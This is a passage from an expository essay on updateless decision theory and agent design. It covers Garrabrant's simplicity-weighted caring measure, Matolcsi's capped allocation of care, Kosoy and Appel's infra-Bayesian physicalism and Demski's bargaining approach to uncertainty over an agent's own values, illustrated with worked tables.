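Kokotajlo pressed a related objection against Garrabrant. Suppose you believe that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it, and also that a teapot orbits the sun between Mars and Jupiter. Infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot, so you could defend your belief by saying that you care more about those copies than about the others. Any theory can recommend normal behaviour if you choose suitable values, so the fact that Garrabrant's theory does so doesn't count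 in its favour. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between the two cases. He compared his position to his view of killing. From his point of view, killing really is bad and simple worlds really do matter more, and both would still be true if he came to think otherwise.

Kokotajlo also imagined that physicists disagree about how to measure simplicity and therefore expect different results from a huge particle collider. Those who expected a different result from the one observed could say that they had made no predictions. They had only cared more about worlds with the other result, and have now learned that they don't live in one. So the experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement. They would still have to take the result into account in later decisions, for the reason given above. But they would never have to admit a mistake, whereas someone who had called the other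 result likely would have to explain why it didn't occur.

Garrabrant's answer to another of Kokotajlo's questions suggests that his weights are more like beliefs than he admits. Kokotajlo bet that if somebody proved that simple worlds exist more, Garrabrant would gladly go back to valuing all worlds equally. If Garrabrant cared about simplicity independently, he should instead multiply his weights by the new measure, giving a world of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ. Garrabrant said that he would not count simplicity twice. A world has only one weight, and an objective weight would replace his subjective one. He therefore uses his caring measure only because he thinks the facts don't determine the weights.

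Someone who weights worlds by simplicity still has to choose a universal Turing machine to measure it. Matolcsi points out that on some convoluted machine, a very short program describes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room, because Bigfoot is built into the machine's language. The usual answer is that changing the machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome, but Matolcsi notes that nobody deciding whether to enter the next room has unlimited evidence.

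The usual argument for Solomonoff's prior, which Dai takes to be its original point, is that it needn't be the right prior, because its predictions eventually agree with those of the right one as long as the right one is computable. He sees a parallel in how much people care about different worlds. A human brain holds only a finite amount of information, so nobody's care can differ too much from some version of the prior. An agent that used the prior would therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it had the wrong values. Dai concludes that it would be risky to use simplicity as a standard for how we ought to care. He thinks some other distribution of care is just as plausible, and that we may need to understand what it means to have a value before we can say which is right.

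### Care for the branches of a quantum world

Philosophers of physics have debated a similar caring measure. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when an experiment has two possible results, both occur, each in its own branch, and the experimenter has a successor in each. If she knows this, nothing about the outcome may be uncertain to her. Hilary Greaves proposed in 2004 that the weights the experimenter uses in her decisions measure how much she cares about each successor. Greaves also held that these weights should match the branches' squared amplitudes, which other interpretations treat as probabilities.

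Her measure has an advantage over B's because physics already supplies a number for each branch. She still has to explain why a rational person should care about each branch in proportion to that number, and she draws on arguments by David Deutsch and David Wallace. B has no comparable number, because the length of a world's program depends on the choice of machine, and a world has no amplitude unless a larger structure contains it.

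Huw Price objects that if all the branches are real, there is more to care about than in an ordinary gamble. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted successors. One option gives them utilities of 10 and 0, and the other gives them 4 each. The weighted sums are 5 and 4, so by that measure she should choose the first. Yet she might think it unfair to leave one successor with nothing, as a parent might about two children. In an ordinary gamble, only one outcome happens, so there is no second person to treat unfairly. Caring about several successors does not require her to add up their utilities.

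The objection applies equally to mathematical worlds, and Garrabrant partly concedes it. He says that, because of risk aversion, he might care more about complex worlds than he would if only one world existed and it had been picked at random using the same weights. B's choices match those of a believer in simple worlds only if B values each world separately and adds up the results, as in the umbrella example. If B cares how good and bad outcomes are spread across worlds, or wants a certain poem to exist in at least one of them, no weights and utilities for each world can make his choices match an ordinary gambler's.

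### Matolcsi's alternative

Matolcsi's first essay is mostly about belief. He rejects defining probability as whatever Solomonoff's prior implies, partly because the prior depends on the choice of machine and partly because it allows only worlds that a computer program could produce. If trustworthy aliens said they had a device that could tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no program can do, someone using the prior would have to give their claim zero probability. He also finds no kind of bet that defines probability for every question. He still thinks probabilities are useful for everyday matters such as rain, assuming the world is roughly as it seems.

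In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he denies that some worlds are objectively more real than others, and he agrees with Garrabrant that how much to care about each world is a personal value judgement. But he doesn't accept that the weights should follow simplicity. He is a mathematician and cares about simplicity a little, but he also cares about the most dramatic, the best and the worst worlds. He puts only about 0.1% of his total care on distributions of worlds that favour mathematical simplicity.

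Matolcsi argues against starting with simplicity alone. He imagines a voice from a burning bush telling him that this is the most just and merciful of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and giving him an excellent explanation of why it contains evil. It would be odd, he argues, to walk away because he had already decided to care only about simple worlds. He thinks people find a simplicity prior appealing because they have seen how well simple laws work, so it would be more honest to start with a broader prior and let that evidence count.

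His framework, which he calls Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, divides his care among many distributions over worlds and moments, and caps the share of his total utility that each can contribute. If a distribution's cap is 2%, he can't gain more than 2% from it, even if he learns that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought. The caps also limit the freedom to exchange weight for utility. A hypothesis with an infinite reward can't outweigh the others, because it can't contribute more than its share.

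Matolcsi calculates that somebody who gives simplicity only 0.1% of his care should not behave very strangely. If the world he sees appears to run on simple laws, he can fully affect the 0.1% that concerns such worlds. He can affect the other 99.9% only through some hidden connection, for instance if a god in the most dramatic world is testing people in worlds that look simple. Matolcsi gives such stories 0.1% and divides by four because they are contrived, which leaves about 0.025% of his total care. The simple worlds therefore account for 0.1/0.125, or 80%, of what he can influence. He raises this to 90% because he seems to live at an unusually important time if the world is as it looks, and to 99% because he has so little idea how to help the other worlds. He admits that the numbers are made up, but they illustrate how evidence can lead two people with very different caring measures to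 act alike.

Matolcsi's other complaint is that an exact formula can be manipulated. If the weight of a place within a world also depends on how briefly one can describe it, a civilization could increase its own weight by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Suppose it takes 60 bits to specify the civilization's location and only 20 to specify "next to the largest obelisk". The civilization's weight would rise by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and every other civilization would have a reason to build a bigger one. People could also try to increase the weight of a world they liked by writing its equations all over the galaxies. If the weights measure how real things are, it is hard to explain why these schemes shouldn't work. If they measure care, Matolcsi can decline to care more about a place because it has an obelisk. He doesn't think he needs to give a formula for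 this, any more than for his other moral views.

Without a formula, he has less to say to people whose care differs greatly from his. He estimates that only about one part in 10,000 of his influence comes from acting as though an existing religion were true. He accepts that people with different values might reasonably arrive at a much larger share, and he would be cautious about calling them crazy.

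## Caring only about computations that the physical world runs

Garrabrant's B kept hoping for his creatures after the computer stopped simulating them, but Vanessa Kosoy has designed an agent that would not. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she and Alexander Appel published in 2021, lets an agent value almost any computation, including the history of a cellular automaton, but the agent counts only the computations that the physical world runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later introduction to the theory, bases this on the view that a thing exists if the universe carries out a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. On that view, a goal can be about physical reality without mentioning particles or sensor readings.

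### The cost of saying where the agent is

Most mathematical models of learning sharply separate an agent from its environment. The agent takes actions and receives observations, and a hypothesis has to predict those observations. The laws of physics alone don't predict them, because the laws describe quantum fields and not what a camera records when it turns two degrees to the right. The agent has to add "bridge rules", which say where it is in the physical world and how physical states translate into what it sees. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the laws may be simple and elegant, but the translation is "something monstrous".

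This matters to an agent that favours simple hypotheses, since even the true hypothesis is now complicated. It also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel turns black, and then one of the constants of nature changes. This exception takes only a few extra bits to state in terms of pixels, but it would be extremely contrived in terms of physics, because one would have to single out a particular camera from all the matter in the universe.

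Kosoy and Appel also worry that someone could exploit the bridge rules. A being in a purely hypothetical universe might simulate the agent's surroundings in a way that makes the agent's place in the simulation much easier to specify than its place in our world. The agent would become confident that it was in the simulation, and the being could then manipulate it. Kosoy and Appel think their design weakens such attacks but doesn't rule them out.

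Goals also need a bridge rule, with the same faults. If an agent wants paperclips and discovers that the world consists of quantum fields, it needs a rule for finding paperclips in the fields. Kosoy and Appel avoid both kinds of rule by describing the world without taking any point of view. The agent knows its own source code, so it looks for places in the described world where that code runs, and it should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

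### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

To look for its code, the agent needs to know what it means for a physical world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs. A "computational universe", y, assigns an output to each program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments, including the mathematically false ones. Each hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states, so one hypothesis can describe atoms and another fields. The hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about which y is correct and which physical state x the world is in.

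This belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by the worst distribution in the set. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent sees one bit a day. It has several hypotheses about the bits on even days, one of them correct, and no idea what governs the odd days. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when two thirds of them are zeros, ordinary updating may fail to find the right hypothesis even about the even days. If it instead allows every possible distribution on the odd days, its set contains the true distribution, so its actual expected utility is at least what it calculates for the worst case.

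In the formal definition, each member of the set is a weighting whose weights sum to at most one, and at least one member's weights sum to exactly one. The set is closed and convex, so it contains every average of its members. It also contains any weighting obtained by reducing the weights in a member.

### One program and one lamp

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ and adds a third item to each pair of y and x. This item, α, is the set of computational universes that the physical state fails to tell apart. If there is only one program, with output 0 or 1, then α = {1} means that the physical state settles that the output is 1, so the program runs. If α = {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the output, and the program doesn't run. A weighting θ on triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

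1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The weighting on pairs that remains must belong to Θ.

If we change the outputs of programs in any way consistent with what the physical state records, the result must still fit the hypothesis.

Suppose the only physical thing is a lamp, and the agent does not know what the program outputs. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. Under another, the lamp is dark whatever the output. The table tests four claims about a case where the output is 1. Leaving the output at 1 fits the hypothesis in every row, so only changing it to 0 can contradict it.

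| Hypothesis | Claim | After changing the output to 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp copies the output | lamp lit, program doesn't run | output 0 with a lit lamp, which Θ excludes | fails |
| lamp copies the output | lamp lit, program runs | 0 is not in {1}, so the triple drops out | passes |
| lamp always dark | lamp dark, program doesn't run | output 0 with a dark lamp, which Θ allows | passes |
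| lamp always dark | lamp dark, program runs | 0 is not in {1}, so the triple drops out | passes |

If a different output from the program would have changed the lamp, the program definitely runs. If the lamp is dark whatever the program outputs, the transform allows both that the program runs and that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel intend this asymmetry. A closer look at the lamp might reveal a small feature that does depend on the program, so a rough description of the world can never show that a program isn't running.

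A noisy lamp falls in between. If it is lit with probability 0.8 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when the output is 0, the two distributions differ by 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability the transform allows for "the program doesn't run" is one minus this difference, so here it is 0.5. The formula gives 0 for the lamp that copies the output and 1 for the lamp that is always dark, as in the table.

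Whether a program counts as running also depends on what the agent already knows about it. Suppose the lamp is always dark, but the agent is certain that the program's output is 1. Changing the output to 0 now gives a combination that Θ excludes, so the program counts as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on its output. Ordinary probabilities cause a similar problem. If the agent gives each output a probability of 0.5, then setting the output to 0 everywhere puts a weight of 1 on "output 0, lamp dark", but Θ allows only 0.5. The theory needs sets of distributions because, according to Kosoy, more or less every program counts as running under ordinary probabilities.

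What counts as running depends partly on what the agent knows, so it is less clear that the agent's goals depend only on the physical world. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. They suggest that when an agent learns a mathematical fact, its knowledge becomes part of the physical state, so another agent that understood it would agree that the world now records the fact. They offer this as a possibility and don't prove it.

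### A loss function on running programs

The agent's goal is to minimize a loss function L(y, α). The loss depends on the outputs of programs and on which facts about those outputs the physical world determines, so it means the same thing under every physical theory. To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states, and mixes the results by their prior weights. It then keeps only the cases in which its own program acts as the policy prescribes, and takes the highest expected loss that remains. It chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

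For an agent that cares about the Game of Life, Kosoy and Appel consider finite pieces of the grid's history that the physical world computes, together with everything in the past that those pieces depend on. They assign each piece the loss that would result if the rest of the history turned out as badly as possible, and the agent's loss is the lowest of these. When A's colleagues stop their simulation, this agent scores all the later steps as though the worst had happened, so it would want the computer to keep running. B, by contrast, thinks the creatures' fate is already settled. Someone who wants diamonds could have a goal of the same form, based on simulations of whatever physics defines a diamond.

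The design doesn't remove goals about counterfactual worlds. The agent still has a prior over physical hypotheses, and the computations a world runs can matter to the agent even if its observations later rule out that world. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 would have been physically real if the coin had landed heads.

Kosoy and Appel depart from Dai's version of updateless choice in one respect. Somebody might run the agent's program on a made-up history, so that it seems to remember days that never happened. Under Dai's rule, the agent's choice also covers what its program does in that case. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for its action on a history only if its program really ran on every earlier part of that history. They add this condition because an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory, but they call this part of the definition tentative.

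### More computation can never be worse

The transform can't show that a program isn't running, so the agent can't act on some preferences. Suppose the program simulates somebody in agony, and the loss is 10 if it runs and 4 if it doesn't. If the agent wires the lamp to copy the program's output, the program runs and the loss is 10. If the agent leaves the lamp dark, the transform allows both that the program runs and that it doesn't, and the agent assumes the worse case, which is again a loss of 10. Since the loss is the same either way, the agent has no reason to prevent the simulation.

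An agent that dislikes a computation behaves exactly as if it considered the computation's absence equally bad. Kosoy and Appel therefore require every loss function to obey their monotonicity principle, under which settling more facts about computations never increases the loss. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either room, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome.

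Therefore, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything the agent cares about. A selfish agent must consider death the worst outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. The loss function that Kosoy and Appel define for such an agent counts only the best-off copy.

People don't think like this, since many would rather have no world than one full of torture. A reader asked Kosoy how her framework could describe humans, and she answered that she didn't know. She and Appel had listed four possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible.

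They thought it most likely that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle and that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since our ancestors never needed to be. Alternatively, the mathematics may be wrong. One could keep only the cases in which as little as possible runs, but this would break the theorems about what happens when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world, and they expected it to interfere with learning. Third, someone who seems to prefer death to torture may give a lot of weight to an afterlife, since nobody can be certain that death is the end. Finally, we might accept the principle and change our minds about torture.

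The afterlife suggestion defends the principle by attributing to people beliefs that many of them would deny. Calling humans imperfect physicalists is more plausible, but then the theory doesn't describe the preferences that make the principle look wrong. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

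Kosoy has since proposed a revision without the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that serve the same purpose. In Kosoy's version, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. To keep this consistent, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must either all run or all not run. When the lamp is always dark, the program doesn't run under the revised transform, so the loss is 4 and the agent can avoid the simulation by leaving the lamp alone. Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects something true about learning, because an agent can discover that a program is running but can never be confident that one isn't.

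### A fixed prior for physics and learning for mathematics

Kosoy has renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. On this view, a physical theory means nothing until one combines it with beliefs about computable mathematics. In a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (listed in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* under 12 December 2025), she argued that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic.

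Her reason is that exploring the physical world can do permanent damage. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven forever and any other leads to Hell. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and the agent learns which environment it is in too late to use the knowledge. Learning theory has no good general account of how to handle such traps, so the agent must rely on its prior. Mathematics is safer to explore, because an agent with enough computing power can run a program, see what it returns and then run another.

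Kosoy expresses this as a limit on regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best policy would have done. Let ξ be the agent's prior about physics, which stays fixed, and let Θ now stand for a hypothesis about mathematics alone. The agent trains by running experiments on a simulator for τ units of computing time, and then acts in the world. Slightly simplified, she requires that for every Θ the agent considers,

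(1/N) Σ_{τ<N} [loss of the agent's policy − loss of the best policy] ≤ ε(Θ, N),

where both losses are expectations under ξ and Θ together, and ε falls to zero as N grows. An agent that meets this condition eventually does about as well as if it had known the relevant mathematics from the start.

The condition makes a difference when Omega uses the same digit of π in every round, where a round is one value of τ. If the digit is even, paying costs $100 each time, and the best policy for that mathematics is to refuse. An agent that paid forever would have an average regret of $100 no matter how large N became, so it has to stop. Kosoy says that her agent would stop paying if Omega reused a digit indefinitely, but would pay if Omega used a new digit each time, for a suitable definition of "new". The agent has not learned anything about a new digit. Her position implies that the agent keeps paying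 if Omega uses a physical coin, because its prior about physics stays fixed.

For learning to be safe, Kosoy has to ignore the side effects of the agent's experiments. These include any value or harm in the computations themselves, which is awkward for a theory whose goals are about which computations the world runs. If the agent simulated someone in agony to learn something, the criterion wouldn't count the agony. She defends this with Yudkowsky's idea that a fair test of an agent depends on its decisions and not on how it reached them.

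### Proofs and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis, and that ignoring the information it adds gives back the original hypothesis. They also showed that if an agent is separate from its environment, and nothing in the environment simulates it on histories that never happen, each policy gets the same loss as in the usual model of decision-making. These proofs cover only finite sets and a finite number of steps.

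The agreement no longer holds when Omega simulates the agent in a situation that never arises. A selfish agent then counts the simulated experience as one of its own. Kosoy and Appel regard this as a flaw that an agent with unselfish goals should be able to avoid, but they left the proof for later work.

The claims about learning have less support. The 2021 theory had no regret bounds, and Kosoy offers the later condition as a standard for agents to meet, without proving that any algorithm meets it. She believes the condition implies something like the eventual learning Demski wants, but leaves a formal demonstration to future work. She also suspects that her agent would come to choose as functional decision theory recommends when a predictor responds smoothly to the probabilities of the agent's actions. Nobody has yet worked out exactly when the agent would behave like a fully updateless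 one.

Her group has made more progress on learning with sets of distributions in general. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory* describes *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a 2025 paper with Appel as first author. The paper extends the most general known theory of regret bounds, by Foster and colleagues, to agents that plan for the worst distribution in a set, though its bounds are not quite as tight. The results don't cover agents that must locate themselves in a physical world, but Kosoy hasn't abandoned that project. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, names Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for eventual proofs about the safety of artificial agents. This alignment proposal depends on the 2021 theory.

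## Puppies or rainbows: acting on a prior over one's own values

The agents in the earlier cases knew what they wanted, even when it was money in a world that never existed or the survival of creatures on a grid that nobody ran. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski considers an updateless agent that doesn't know what it wants. He is writing for people who think a future machine superintelligence should be updateless, because an updateful one would want to bind its own later choices. They also think it should learn human values by observing people, because those values are too complicated for anyone to write down.

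Demski calls this second process value learning. He uses the term broadly enough to include a machine that simply trusts what people tell it about their wishes, as long as it starts out uncertain. The two views seem to conflict, because learning sounds like updating and an updateless agent never revises its prior.

### When each hypothesis counts only its own world

Suppose that before building the machine, people have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, puppies and rainbows. The machine will fill the universe with one or the other. If humans value rainbows, a universe of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe of puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, a universe of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and a universe of rainbows is worth 0. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have observed enough of humans to determine whether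 it is in "rainbow-world" or "puppy-world".

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| make the opposite of what humans value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is to follow the evidence, as the splitting result predicts, so the machine acts as if it had learned what humans value. A lopsided prior wouldn't change the best policy. If the prior gave rainbows 99%, following the evidence would be worth 99.9 and always making rainbows would be worth 99.

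### When each hypothesis counts both worlds

Now suppose that both hypotheses are nosy. If humans value rainbows, a rainbow in puppy-world is as good as a rainbow in rainbow-world, and if they value puppies, the same goes for puppies.

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 0 | 90 + 90 | 90 |
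| always make rainbows | 100 + 100 | 0 | 100 |
| make the opposite of what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Always making rainbows is now the best policy. In puppy-world, the machine sees that humans love puppies and fills their universe with rainbows anyway. It understands what these humans want, but it values its options by its prior, which stays the same whatever it sees. By that prior, making puppies in puppy-world counts for 0.5 × 90 = 45, and making rainbows there counts for 0.5 × 100 = 50.

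Hypotheses can also be nosy to a lesser degree. Let w be the weight that each gives to the other world, if its own world has a weight of 1. Then

EV(always rainbows) = 50 + 50w and EV(follow the evidence) = 95.

The value of following the evidence doesn't depend on w, because a machine with that policy makes no rainbows in puppy-world and no puppies in rainbow-world. Always making rainbows is better when 50 + 50w is greater than 95, which means w is above 0.9. So with even odds and similar stakes, the hypotheses can assign a good deal of value to what happens in each other's worlds before the machine stops responding to the evidence.

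The margin is smaller if the odds are uneven. If r is the prior probability that humans value rainbows, the machine follows the evidence only when r/(1 − r) is between 0.9w and 0.9/w. With w at 0.5, r has to be between about 0.31 and 0.64. With w at 1, the two limits meet at about 0.47. If r is outside the limits, the machine does the same thing in both worlds, whatever it observes.

### How one world can contain facts about another

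It may seem impossible for the value of one world to depend on what happens in another. Demski treats a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every proposition, and a utility function as a rule that turns such an assignment into a number. The machine's utility function first checks the proposition about what humans value. If humans value puppies, it checks each location for a puppy and adds up the results. It does this only in puppy-world, so one would expect it to count only the puppies there.

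But some of the propositions that are true in puppy-world may be about what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. You can accept this without believing that other possible worlds are real, or even that there is a fact about what would have happened in them, because a good proxy is enough. Somebody in puppy-world might think through in detail how rainbow-world would have gone, or run a simulation of it. Mathematics alone may also be enough, because if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics contains a description of rainbow-world, or a close approximation to one.

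Demski calls such propositions "windows to other worlds". A nosy hypothesis is a utility function that depends on them. By this definition, Garrabrant's B has nosy values because he cares about the Game of Life in the abstract. A puppy-lover who counted puppy-shaped patterns in the automaton's history would also have nosy values.

As with the automaton, what lies beyond these windows affects the machine's choice only if it depends on the machine's policy. A description of rainbow-world depends on that policy because it includes the machine. Kosoy's requirement that computations count only if they are physically run would close the mathematical window, but not the one that opens when somebody in puppy-world runs a simulation.

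The same effect can arise without nosy values. As in counterfactual mugging, Omega could simulate in puppy-world what the machine does in rainbow-world, then create or destroy puppies depending on the result. So removing every nosy value from the prior wouldn't guarantee that the machine acts as if it had updated.

Demski treats "what humans value" as one more proposition, which also turns uncertainty about values into uncertainty about the world. He believes the whole problem can be restated as uncertainty about which prior is correct. When a reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he replied that updateless decision theory already makes the distinction between probabilities and values less clear, because its probabilities feel more like a "caring measure" of how much one cares about each possible world.

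### Cows, Zeus and a cosmic ray

Demski credits Alexander Appel, Kosoy's co-author, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, with discovering and naming nosy neighbors. They first discussed the idea publicly in 2018, in the comments on Demski's *Complete Class*. Demski asked cousin_it to imagine an updateless agent that is unsure whether vegetarianism or meat-eating is right. Eating meat is bad in both the world where vegetarianism is right and the world where meat-eating is right, according to a nosy vegetarian hypothesis, but only in the first according to one that is not nosy.

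cousin_it thought nosy preferences were irrational and not worth modelling. He compared them to thanking Zeus for the news that cows have feelings, and then adding that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had said that they were unfeeling brutes.

Diffractor replied that this was pretty much the idea and didn't seem so irrational. If you look at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good, you might reasonably hope that a cosmic ray strikes an agent there and reverses the sign of its utility function.

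cousin_it then offered a reading that involves no nosy preferences. Suppose a computer reports that cows have feelings, and you conclude that eating them would be wrong even if the computer had malfunctioned and reported the opposite. This is valid reasoning, but the malfunction happens in a world where cows do have feelings. The hypothesis that they have feelings already covers that world, and the report is ordinary uncertain evidence about which world you are in. A nosy preference would go further and forbid eating cows where they really feel nothing.

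For cows, that does seem unreasonable, but other values are harder to dismiss. Someone who likes vanilla ice cream doesn't mind that she would have eaten chocolate if she had preferred it, but someone who hates cruelty may well be troubled that she would have enjoyed it if she had been brought up differently. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, a reader objected to Demski's suggestion of calling hypotheses that aren't nosy "nice neighbors", because such neighbors don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

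Diffractor's main concern was practical. An updateless agent that has a prior over values chooses its action a in world k to maximise

Σ_h p(h) · c_h(k) · u_h(a),

where c_h(k) is how much weight hypothesis h gives to world k. Every hypothesis that gives weight to our world therefore affects what the agent does here, so Diffractor thought it would be a bad idea to build an agent whose prior includes utility functions with preferences over all worlds.

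The problem can be much worse with many hypotheses than with two. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, each true in a different world. One says that humans value puppies. Another 20 are variants on which rainbows are worth 100 in the world where that variant is true and 100w in every other world. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, so they count for 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, while rainbows count for 20 × 0.01 × 100w = 20w. The machine therefore makes rainbows there if w is above 0.045.

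Demski suggested that nosiness might be self-limiting. If care has a fixed total, as probability does, giving some of it to other worlds leaves less for one's own. In the invented example, suppose each rainbow hypothesis has 100 points of care, with half for its own world and the rest spread evenly over the other 99. Rainbows in puppy-world then count for only about 0.1, and the machine makes puppies. This limit would not help with Demski's two worlds, since it would only halve every number in his second table. He called the claim plausible but didn't prove it, and the usual definition of a utility function imposes no such limit.

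### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski rejects giving nosy hypotheses a weight of zero, because human values may well be nosy. A commenter suggested a similar fix, in which the machine matches its output to the values it observes where it is instead of trying to promote those values everywhere. The machine would then follow the evidence, but if humans do care about other worlds, it would neglect part of what they value.

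Demski prefers to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The bargaining is a metaphor for a calculation that the agent does by itself, using Nash's rule for fair bargains. The calculation starts from a fallback policy, π₀, which is what the agent would do if the parties couldn't agree. Demski uses the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Let U_h(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true. The agent then chooses

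π* = the policy π that maximises Π_h [U_h(π) − U_h(π₀)],

where Π means that the gains for all the hypotheses are multiplied together. It considers only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis. Without this condition, as a commenter pointed out, the agent could choose a policy that is worse than the fallback under both of two hypotheses, because the product of two losses is positive.

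The fallback responds to evidence, so a hypothesis about human values influences it more as that hypothesis becomes more probable. Whatever humans turn out to value, the chosen policy has at least as much expected utility by those values as an updateful machine would have had. The proposal makes explicit some ideas from an essay on "open-minded" updatelessness by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a third contributor. Demski had defended such a view in 2024, but without a concrete method.

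In the second table, the fallback is to follow the evidence, which is worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Compared with this, always making rainbows would gain 100 in the first case and lose 90 in the second, while always making puppies would lose 100 and gain 90. Splitting each universe between the two doesn't help, because replacing rainbows with puppies produces the same gains and losses in both universes. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so the machine keeps following the evidence and makes puppies for the humans who value them.

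The agent follows the evidence only if it defaults to the fallback when policies tie. Making the opposite of what humans value has the same pair of values, 100 and 90, and so does tossing one fair coin to decide between rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere. The product is therefore zero for all three policies.

### A bargain that helps both sides

The machine can score higher under both hypotheses if each world is better suited to making what has value under the other world's hypothesis. Suppose the machine can make either 100 rainbows or 300 puppies in rainbow-world, and either 300 rainbows or 90 puppies in puppy-world. Under one hypothesis each rainbow is worth one point, and under the other each puppy is worth one point, regardless of which world it is made in.

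| Policy | Rainbows in total (gain) | Puppies in total (gain) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| make what humans value | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 0 |
| always make rainbows | 400 (+300) | 0 (−90) | not allowed |
| always make puppies | 0 (−100) | 390 (+300) | not allowed |
| make the opposite | 300 (+200) | 300 (+210) | 42,000 |

The machine makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world. An updateful machine would never make this exchange, because after observing the humans it would care only about the hypothesis that the evidence confirmed.

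An ordinary updateless machine whose prior gives even odds would also make the exchange, because it values the exchange at 300 and always making rainbows at 200. The two designs act differently if the prior is lopsided. If the prior gives rainbows a probability of 0.8, always making rainbows is worth 0.8 × 400 = 320, so the ordinary machine never makes a puppy, while the bargaining machine still makes the exchange.

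Demski describes this as replacing the agent's "honest prior" with a "fair prior". In the example, making the opposite has the highest expected value when the probability of rainbows is between about 0.23 and 0.75. The bargaining machine therefore acts like an ordinary updateless machine with a prior in this range, even though its honest prior is 0.8.

Demski's *Complete Class* explains a theorem that every Pareto-optimal policy has such a prior. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better under one hypothesis and at least as good under the rest. Suppose three options are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) under two hypotheses. No prior makes the first one best. Tossing a coin between the other two is worth (5.5, 5.5), so the first option is not Pareto-optimal once the agent can randomise. If we plot the values of all the options and their mixtures, a Pareto-optimal policy lies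 on the edge of the shape they form. We can draw a straight line through it that separates the shape from everything that would be better under both hypotheses, and the slope of this line gives the prior.

The theorem doesn't guarantee every hypothesis a positive weight in this prior. In the comments, the LessWrong contributor jessicata gave the example of a forecaster who always assigns a probability of zero to heads. No other forecast does better if the coin lands tails, but only someone certain of tails would choose it. Demski accepted the correction. In his later proposal, the fallback therefore protects unlikely hypotheses by setting a minimum for each one.

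### Weighting the hypotheses

Demski also considers raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability before multiplying. This makes the result depend less on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If we split a hypothesis with probability 0.8 into two identical copies with probability 0.4 each, a gain of x still contributes x^0.4 · x^0.4 = x^0.8.

The weighting doesn't favour unlikely hypotheses when the gains are smaller than one, as a commenter worried it would, because the choice of units doesn't affect which policy has the largest product. If we measure the gains under one hypothesis in units a hundred times as large, the product shrinks by the same factor for every policy.

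Suppose the prior gives rainbows a probability of 0.8 and the machine can divide its resources within each world. With the weighted rule, it makes only rainbows in puppy-world, and in rainbow-world it spends 16% of its resources on rainbows and the rest on puppies. This yields 316 rainbows and 252 puppies, which is somewhat more rainbows, the more likely goal, than with the unweighted rule.

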